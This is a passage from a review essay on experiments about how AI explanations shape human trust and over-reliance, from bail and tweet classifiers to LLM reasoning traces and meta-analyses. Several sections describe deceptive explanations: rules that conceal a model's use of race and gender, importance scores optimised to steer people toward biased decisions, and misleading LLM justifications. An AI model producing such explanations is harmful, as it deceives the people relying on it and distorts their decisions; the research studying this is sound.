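In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the Baseline group mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule, and only three people came close, for example by naming race and family income. A law student called the model unfair because grades, test scores and law-school rankings are imperfect predictors, but the model used none of these.

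Jacovi and Miller's account implied that accurate but irrelevant information might produce unwarranted trust, and this experiment supports that. The experiment does not show which information was responsible, because the last group saw several additions at once. No group saw the actual rule, so the effect of a faithful explanation was not tested for comparison. The participants earned $15 an hour and had no stake in whether the candidates passed.

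### Faithful and random highlights compared

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied the quality of the model and of its explanation separately. They analysed answers from 286 people who acted as a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled 15 tweets described as "very similar" with a classifier's help. The second set was the same as the first, so the researchers could see who had changed their mind.

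The researchers used three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. They made the worst one by training the same design as the best one on reversed labels. Participants saw highlights on the four words that mattered most to the classifier, on four random words, or on no words. This gave nine groups of about 32 people each.

The researchers first checked the highlights by running the classifiers on the highlighted words alone. When the words were chosen for their importance, the classifiers gave the same label as for the full tweet at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% for random words. Like the sufficiency score, this test shows that the chosen words were enough to produce the label, which is good but incomplete evidence that the highlights were faithful.

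The table gives the average trust score from a questionnaire, followed by how often people switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one when they had the chance.

| Classifier's accuracy | Measure | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Reported trust | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 97% | Switched to a wrong label | 36% | 17% | 6% |
| 76% | Reported trust | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
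| 76% | Switched to a wrong label | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% | Reported trust | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% | Switched to a wrong label | 7% | 7% | 9% |

Reported trust depended mainly on the classifier's accuracy. Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust checks for this kind of response to a change in ability, although in this experiment different people used each classifier. Neither kind of highlight increased reported trust in any classifier. Both kinds lowered reported trust in the most accurate classifier, but only random highlights lowered it in the classifier with the middle accuracy.

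With the most accurate classifier, people who saw faithful highlights reported less trust than those who saw none, but were six times as likely to switch to one of its wrong labels. If this result is reliable, it is the clearest case here of an accurate explanation increasing over-reliance. But a classifier that is 97% accurate makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, so the 36% represents no more than about a dozen people. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable, and the other two classifiers did not show this pattern.

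Another result shows that people answer questionnaires loosely. The worst classifier always gave the opposite label to the best one, so it was equally predictable. Anyone who noticed this could have reversed its answers and been right 97% of the time. Yet people rated it much less predictable, at about 2 compared with about 3 for the best, perhaps because their low opinion of it affected all their answers.

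### Explanations that hide the use of race

Random highlights often look odd, so people may dismiss them. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested false explanations that looked sensible. Their theorem shows that explanations of this kind can match every decision a model makes. The 47 participants, whom they described as domain experts, were all law students. Sixteen said they knew in depth how bail is decided, and the other 31 had some familiarity with the process.

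The students first said which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. They ruled out race and gender above all, and most wanted to include previous jail time and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used the facts the students had ruled out and omitted the ones they wanted. It consisted of a few readable rules, one of which classified African American men who did not pay rent as risky. Its predictions were correct for about 83% of the defendants in the test data.

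In the main experiment, 41 students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
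| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations had nearly the same fidelity, so fidelity cannot account for the differences in trust. Trust depended on whether the students saw race and gender in the explanations, as the students confirmed in their written reasons. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations instead of causes, but the warning did not prevent the high levels of trust.

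Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing the third explanation than after seeing the model itself. The difference is too large to dismiss, but the exact ratio means little because each group had only about ten students. In the group that saw the model itself, 9.1% is one student out of eleven. If one more had said yes, the ratio would have been less than five.

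The students answered one hypothetical question and made no bail decisions with the model's help. The experiment therefore measured how much trust they reported, not how much they relied on the model, and a wrong answer would have had no consequences for them.

The experiment also shows that a faithful explanation can help people reject a faulty model. Nearly all the students who saw the real rules rejected the model, because they could recognise the fault from the words "race" and "gender". The people who saw the apartment model's weights had a harder task, because adding money for a bathroom was not obviously wrong. They could notice the fault only by considering that weight together with an unusual apartment.

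Another six students could ask for different views of the bail model, including how it treated people of different races and genders. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result supports Jacovi and colleagues' advice to let readers question a model.

### Explanations with no content

Some researchers have tested whether people respond to the mere presence of a reason. The idea comes from a 1978 psychology experiment that Papenmeier and colleagues describe, in which people were more likely to grant a request if it came with a reason, even a nonsensical one. When granting the request had more serious consequences, people paid attention to whether the reason was informative.

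Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how explanations affected trust in a prototype program that recommended food. The 30 participants received a real explanation, no explanation or a "placebic" one, which looked like an explanation but conveyed no information. They found that placebic explanations may produce similar levels of reported trust to real ones. However, with only 30 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

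Meaningless explanations can also reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to humans or did not. When the explanations made little sense, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. Researchers can compare these estimates directly with the real figure, which they can't do with answers to a trust questionnaire.

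The results may differ from those of the food study because people can see when an explanation points to the wrong part of a photograph, whereas an empty reason for recommending a meal contains nothing that looks wrong.

### Explanations optimised to change decisions

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, went further and designed false explanations around people's reactions. They used four tasks: predicting income, predicting reoffending, detecting biased text and detecting toxic text. Their method had three steps:

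1. They recorded how people made decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation together with scores for the importance of each feature or word.
2. They trained a neural network to predict those decisions.
3. They used the network to search for importance scores that would push people towards a chosen decision. The scores still had to support the AI's recommendation as a whole.

The researchers did not use the AI model to make the new scores, so the scores could match its reasoning only by accident. In one experiment, they chose scores to make people's decisions unfair, for instance by encouraging them to predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women. Other participants saw the same recommendations with explanations from LIME or SHAP.

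The altered scores made decisions significantly more unequal on at least one measure in three of the four tasks, and had a weaker effect in the same direction in the fourth. People did not rate these explanations as significantly less transparent or useful than the others, and they reported about the same level of trust, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the manipulation.

The same method could also help people. When Li and Yin chose scores to encourage people to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks, although the scores were still false accounts of the model. The punctuation heat map that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined was also false but helpful, whereas Li and Yin showed the effect in real participants.

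However, false explanations do not always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers. Some received "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful. Fewer of these people followed the AI than of those who received no explanation, and participants generally preferred their own intuitions. People often have opinions about songs, and an explanation may give them something to disagree with.

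### Why the results conflict

The table compares what participants said about a model with how they responded when it was wrong. For Li and Yin, it instead compares what participants said with how unfair the participants' decisions were.

| Experiment | Explanation | Reported trust | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | The model's real weights | No consistent change in confidence | Worse correction of errors in three of four experiments |
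| University of Michigan | Heat maps of biased models, faithfulness unknown | Not a main outcome | No significant change in accuracy |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, best classifier | Faithful highlights | Lower | More switches to wrong labels |
| Correll and colleagues | True but irrelevant facts | Higher | More over-reliance |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | False explanation without race or gender | Higher | Not measured |
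| Li and Yin | Scores altered to cause bias | No significant difference | More unequal decisions |

Neither trust nor reliance consistently followed the accuracy of the explanation. Irrelevant facts and a false explanation raised reported trust, while faithful highlights lowered it. Among the law students, a false account produced a great deal of trust, whereas the true rules produced little. The direction of the effect often depended on whether the explanation looked sensible, which fits the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. But the Eurovision result is an exception, and Ehsan and colleagues found that unlabelled numbers can make a robot seem intelligent, so an explanation may impress people without making sense to them.

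The results disagree partly because the experiments use different measures. People who missed the bathroom problem could have followed the model's price without having a high opinion of the model, because they overlooked the layout. A person can also report high trust in a model and still reject a particular output. An experiment that records only reported trust or only reliance can therefore miss an effect on the other. Over-reliance alone is weak evidence of over-trust, since distraction can also cause it.

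The experiments also made different comparisons. Correll and colleagues compared more information with less, and the law students saw either the true rules or a substitute for them. Only the tweet experiment compared faithful explanations, unfaithful ones and none for the same model. Its random highlights were both unfaithful and implausible, so it could not separate the effects of those two faults. Separating them would require a fourth group with highlights that looked sensible but did not reflect the classifier.

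Most of the experiments also lacked the risk that Jacovi and Miller consider necessary for trust. Li and Yin's experiment was a clear exception. It paid participants $1.20, plus a $1 bonus if they were more than 85% accurate, which meant getting at least 13 of 15 cases right. The AI for predicting reoffending was right only 62% of the time, so participants who accepted all its recommendations were unlikely to earn the bonus. The altered explanations still influenced people's decisions, although losing a dollar is a much smaller risk than releasing a dangerous defendant or missing a case of pneumonia.

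## Experiments on trust in explanations written by language models

Unlike a coloured map of a mole, which a patient has to interpret, a language model's explanation is written in ordinary sentences. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note that these models rarely give an answer without supporting details. They think this is probably because companies train models on people's preferences, and people prefer longer answers. Such training rewards explanations that sound plausible. It is usually unknown whether the details describe how the model reached its answer, and the text can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

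Some models show users their full reasoning traces, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show something closer to a summary. Other explanations are justifications that a model writes after giving its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared all three kinds of explanation.

### Exam problems that most participants could not solve

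Participants judged whether a language model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. They had finished high school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

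The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning traces are available. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- the answer only
- the answer and the full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace
- the answer and a one-sided justification, which a different model wrote when asked why the answer was correct
- the answer and two-sided arguments, in which that other model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

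The most important figure is how often people accepted wrong answers. It can be calculated from recall (the share of right answers that people accepted) and precision (the share of accepted answers that were right). With traces, recall was 76.0% and precision was 57.9%. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people would accept 76 right answers, which would be 57.9% of all the answers they accepted. They would therefore accept about 131 answers (76 ÷ 0.579), of which about 55 would be wrong.

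The table gives the results of this calculation for each group. The paper also directly reports how often participants accepted wrong answers, and those figures are slightly different.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers, calculated | Accepted wrong answers, reported directly | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
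| Summary of trace | 64.6% | 52% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| One-sided justification | 75.0% | 58% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided arguments | 67.7% | 47% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

### Do reasoning traces persuade without informing?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative" because they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. Their figures for traces do not support this. Compared with the answer alone, traces raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by only 2 points, or not at all according to the directly reported figures.

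Traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided arguments did, though the paper also describes two-sided arguments as the only format that helped. With either format, people accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 8 points when they saw the answer alone. The paper's conclusion fits one-sided justifications better, since these raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points, although they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

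The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By this measure, false trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. Yet they state in the introduction that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they attribute the high false trust for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge, but they recruited all five groups in the same way.

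False trust, measured as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. People who saw one-sided justifications accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but they also accepted so many more right answers that the wrong share was smaller.

The significance tests compare each of the other groups only with the two-sided group, so they do not show whether traces differ from the answer alone. Only two of the 12 comparisons of people's judgements were significant. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times higher with a one-sided justification than with two-sided arguments (p = 0.017), and people who saw only the answer made fewer correct judgements than the two-sided group (p = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for making 12 comparisons.

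The study was also small. The 95% confidence interval for how often people accepted wrong answers ran from 44% to 63% with traces and from 44% to 64% with the answer alone, so traces could have made people noticeably better or worse at rejecting wrong answers without the study detecting it.

On problems that participants said they could not solve, those who saw traces were the most accurate. They judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 56.7% for two-sided arguments and 46.7% for the answer alone. These subgroups are even smaller, but they represent the situation the researchers set out to study.

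Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications and 56.5% of the traces. DeepSeek R1 had generated the traces while working out its answers, whereas a different model had written the justifications. As with the robots that thought out loud, people preferred the explanation that was less connected to the actual process.

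People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called its trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. A clear trace may persuade people, but people who already believe an answer may also be more likely to call its trace helpful.

### Arguments for and against

Readers in the exam study accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments. One published example suggests how these arguments might help. The model had evaluated an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer only listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of ½. If the objections to wrong answers were more specific, readers could have noticed the difference, though this is a guess.

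In another experiment, two-sided arguments made people's judgements worse. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of answers to common-sense questions, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). A language model had written arguments for and against each answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was the bedroom. The argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms.

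When raters saw both arguments, their ratings of right answers fell by about 0.7 points, while their ratings of wrong answers hardly changed. The difference between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0 for questions about social situations, and from 1.9 to 1.5 for questions about general knowledge. Showing only the arguments in favour also reduced the difference, because it raised the ratings of wrong answers and lowered those of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious.

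The common-sense study measured plausibility ratings, while the exam study measured decisions about whether to accept a model's answer. But the results may both be right. People can already answer common-sense questions, so an argument against the right answer mostly adds doubt. People who cannot solve an exam problem have little knowledge for such an argument to undermine. The exam study provides weak evidence of the same pattern, since few participants knew the answers. When participants said they knew the answer to a problem, they judged the model's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with the answer alone but only 61.5% of the time with two-sided arguments.

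### Sources, contradictions and tone

Kim and colleagues tested explanations with a larger group of 308 participants, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

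| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both, so they increased over-reliance as well as justified reliance. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who clicked on a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Those who clicked may also have been more careful in general.

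Some explanations contradicted themselves. Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The contradictions arose by chance in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so the difference could partly be due to those three questions.

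In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants a picture, a short story, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour depicted was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put errors into the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

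| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most of the contradictions and fabrications, and trusted the system less when they did. Among people who were shown flawed reasoning, those who reported the error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the rating for intact reasoning. Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice and also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six current models.

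The researchers also changed the tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". People reported errors 50.4% of the time when the tone was hesitant and 40.5% when it was confident, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was intact, so part of the drop may come from people less often reporting errors that weren't there. However, the confident tone had its largest effect when steps were missing.

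### Explanations meant to mislead

Someone could also deliberately use a language model to write convincing explanations for wrong answers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 questions each. Ten came with the right answer and a valid explanation, and 30 with a wrong answer and a misleading explanation. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based their rating on.

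In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. Their average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a significant difference. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge instead, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. This comparison exaggerates how easily explanations mislead people, because anyone who recognised a wrong answer would probably have credited their own knowledge. That would leave mainly people who could not tell the answer was wrong among those who credited the explanation.

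On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (4.72 against 4.52). Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much trust the explanations added.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared AI feedback with and without explanations. Their 589 participants rated whether 20 statements were true, saw feedback from an AI system and could then change their ratings. Incorrect feedback changed more minds when it included an explanation than when it only labelled the statement true or false. These deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, but participants found them less credible when the reasons did not logically support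 the conclusion.

### Advice in several parts

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured separately whether people accepted correct advice and whether they rejected wrong advice. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model gave advice based on each car's photographs and specifications, and was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations in ordinary language.

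Explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). They did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them (p = 0.515). Because most of the advice was correct, following it more often improved decisions overall. In 100 cases, people would make about 62 correct decisions without explanations and 65 with them. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, since the effects on following correct and incorrect advice did not differ significantly.

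Some participants also saw two more verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. With these verdicts, people accepted correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The change came from cases in which the two verdicts agreed, where people overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the verdicts. Agreement was not a sign of better advice, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed.

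### What the experiments varied instead of faithfulness

None of these experiments measured whether the explanations were faithful. They show how people respond to plausible text, not to faithful or unfaithful text.

To produce Theta's explanations, the researchers picked an answer and asked a language model why it was correct. Fan and colleagues also assigned the answers in advance. These explanations cannot show how a model chose the answer, because the model did not choose it. Danry and colleagues varied whether explanations were truthful and logical. Park and colleagues describe the intact reasoning in their study as "faithful", but they checked it against the picture and the story, not against how the model worked.

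The used-car advice looks more like an account of real reasoning, but the display could also mislead. The model produced its overall advice in a separate request, directly from the photographs and specifications, so the two partial verdicts were not steps towards it, although a reader could easily think they were. In the exam study, the traces could have influenced the answers, but nobody tested whether they did.

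*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu et al., 2024) came closest to varying the faithfulness of explanations. In the study, 99 people imagined being reporters who used an AI assistant to write headlines. The researchers made some of the assistant's explanations false by instructing the language model to misstate its reasons. Trust did not differ significantly between the types of explanation when participants rated responses one at a time, but they placed the false explanations lower when they ranked responses side by side.

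Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the ordinary explanations were accurate without checking. People saw only the text, so they could not have been reacting directly to unfaithfulness when they ranked the false explanations lower. The false explanations must have read worse in some way, so faithfulness and plausibility probably varied together. Mayne and colleagues did test whether explanations helped predict what a model would do, but the readers in their study were other language models.

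### How to separate faithfulness from plausibility

An experiment could separate the two by using the same text as a faithful explanation of one model and an unfaithful explanation of another:

1. Researchers train two copies of a language model to diagnose heart disease, one relying on blood pressure and the other on age. They change each detail in turn to confirm which one affects the answers.
2. Two groups of participants each see one copy's answers, for patients whose blood pressure and age point to the same diagnosis. Both groups read that the answer was based on blood pressure. This is true of only one copy, but everything on the screen is identical.
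3. Both groups then see new patients whose blood pressure and age point to different diagnoses. They get the model's answer without an explanation, decide whether to accept it, and earn money for correct decisions. The two copies are wrong equally often.
4. A third group goes through the same steps without ever seeing an explanation.

After the second step, the first two groups should trust the model equally, apart from chance, because they have seen the same things. If they trust it more than the third group does, plausible text is the cause. The third step tests faithfulness. For example, a participant who knows that the model relies on blood pressure can expect it to miss heart disease in patients who take medicine that lowers their blood pressure. That expectation would be useless or even harmful with the copy that relies on age. If participants with the faithful explanation reject more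 wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, the explanation's accuracy has helped them.

Further groups could read an explanation that cites a seemingly irrelevant factor, such as the day of the appointment. One of these groups would use a model that does rely on that factor. This would show whether people can benefit from a faithful explanation that they find implausible.

The groups would have to be larger than those in the exam study. If people accept 54% of wrong answers when given no explanation, each group would have to judge about 375 wrong answers for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 64%. That would take 94 people judging four each, or more if one person's judgements tend to be alike.

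## Studies of professionals, and pooled results from many experiments

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online workers with little experience with the tools they saw. People who use explanations in their jobs might read them more critically. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this with data scientists, who often use explanations to check a model for faults before anyone relies on it.

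### How data scientists read their own tools

The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into census records from 1994. They trained models on the records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one case, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as an analyst might when filling in missing values. The models then gave unusually high predictions for people aged 38.

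Eleven data scientists each used one of two popular tools to explore the data and a model. Five used SHAP, which calculated Shapley values for a complex model made of many decision trees. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which calculates a separate score for each feature and adds them up. Charts of these scores accurately show how a GAM reaches its predictions.

The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, but only four noticed the problem with age 38. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

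One GAM user saw the peak at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart correctly showed that the model favoured people aged 38, but the user mistook this for a fact about incomes. A SHAP user compared the peak with the data and was reassured when they matched, but they matched because the model had learned from the altered ages.

Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". This trust is unwarranted by Jacovi and Miller's definition if it would persist after a change that made the tool worse. Two participants instead made little use of the tools, one of them because the charts came with no interpretation.

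Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the normal charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts did affect their judgment. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. They seem to have blamed the model for a fault in the charts, as we would expect if people cannot tell an unfaithful explanation from a faithful explanation of a strange model.

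The altered charts did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for use. About two thirds of all participants rated its readiness above the midpoint of the scale. Many based their rating on intuition and past experience, and one cited the model's performance figures, so the charts may have had little influence on the ratings. Few people understood the charts well enough to use them properly. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% accurately described what the scores represented, and 54.6% did not understand them at all.

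People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This suggests that training helps, but the evidence is weak because the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance and the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27.

### Evidence from workplaces

Professionals bring knowledge and habits that a study with online workers cannot reproduce. For example, a study of housing prices would not have shown that data scientists trust a tool because their colleagues use it. But Kaur and colleagues' participants worked with unfamiliar data in a single session, and nobody would suffer if they approved a bad model. Similarly, the clinicians who saw heat maps of biased medical models judged written cases instead of treating patients.

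Evidence about other professional decisions is consistent with the laboratory results. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes research on innovation screening, in which people decide which new ideas to pursue. Narrative explanations could discourage "productive overrides", where a person correctly rejects a flawed AI recommendation.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, used three language models to search 1,339 reported AI incidents for cases in which people had relied on a system without adequate checks. The number of such cases rose as AI became more common. In one well-known incident, lawyers submitted a brief that cited six court cases a language model had invented. These records show that over-reliance causes harm outside the laboratory, but without a comparison group they cannot show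 whether explanations make over-reliance more or less common.

### Effects on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. Combining the results of many studies can reveal effects too small for any one of them to detect. All 33 studies measured how often people made correct decisions in classification tasks, and each participant received only one kind of help.

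People given AI predictions with explanations outperformed people given no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of this benefit came from the predictions. Compared with predictions alone, explanations improved accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 15 percentage points, this would be a gain of about 1.4 points.

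The true gain may be smaller still. The average gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, due to problems such as unclear randomisation, and 0.05 in studies with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Haag also estimated that real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for 50% of the variation in results (I²). Most of this came from five unusual results. Without them, I² fell to 15% and the average gain stayed about the same. The type of explanation did not account for the differences between studies. Feature-importance scores did slightly better than examples of similar cases or descriptions of what would change the output, but the three types did not differ significantly.

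An increase in accuracy can hide an increase in over-reliance. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people make the correct decision whenever they accept a right output or reject a wrong one:

| What people see | Right outputs accepted, out of 80 | Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60 | 8 | 72 |
| Prediction and explanation | 66 | 11 | 75 |

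In this example, explanations raise accuracy by 3 points, but over-reliance rises from 40% to 55% of wrong outputs. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review by Fok and Weld, raises the same concern about published experiments. In some of them, people did better with explanations than with predictions alone, but never better than the AI by itself. The explanations may therefore have helped simply by persuading people to accept more of the AI's recommendations.

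People can also remain much less accurate than an AI after seeing its explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants became more confident over the three stages, but the explanations did not make them more accurate. The statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

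### Combining people and AI

A stricter test is whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, which researchers call synergy. If a person is right 65% of the time, an AI 80% and the two together 74%, the AI has helped the person, but synergy is negative because the AI alone would have done better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that synergy was negative on average. The analysis included 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. Combinations did better than either alone when people working alone were more accurate than the AI, but explanations did not produce synergy.

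Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same results to see whether people had a chance to learn. The typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback about which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 articles included conditions with such feedback.

| Conditions with explanations | Number of results | Synergy, in standard deviations | 95% credible interval |
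|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The comparison is with the better of the person and the AI, not with an AI that gives no explanation, so the negative figure does not mean that explanations made people less accurate. The difference between the rows suggests that explanations work better when people can find out which outputs were wrong. But none of the experiments assigned some people to receive feedback and others not to, so another difference between the studies could explain this. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

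Feedback could help people even if the explanations are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map marks punctuation whenever the model is wrong. Users could discover this pattern after a few cases, but only if they were told the right answers. Better results with feedback would therefore not show that people had learned how the model worked.

### Effects on trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a statistically significant positive correlation between explainability and trust. They describe it as moderate and conclude that explainability is neither the only nor the main influence on trust. The correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved that trust.

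None of these meta-analyses measures over-reliance directly, and they can't show whether faithful explanations work better than unfaithful ones. Haag wanted to examine the validity of the explanations but could not, because most studies did not report it. Haag also excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output, to make the rest easier to compare, but this removed some of the experiments most relevant to whether people understood the model. Atf and Lewis do not report classifying explanations by faithfulness, and Berger and colleagues compared studies by whether they provided explanations and feedback. The averages therefore combine results for explanations whose accuracy is unknown and probably varies widely.

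### When people bother to check

Explanations could help in some situations and do harm in others even if their average effect is close to zero. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Vasconcelos and colleagues, argues that people decide whether to check an AI's output by weighing the effort against the benefit. On this account, explanations reduce over-reliance if they make checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

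For example, suppose a wrong decision costs someone $1, the AI is right 90% of the time, and a careful check would catch every error. Checking then saves 10 cents per case on average. If the person values the effort of working out the answer alone at 25 cents, they will accept the AI's output, but they will check it if an explanation reduces that effort to 5 cents.

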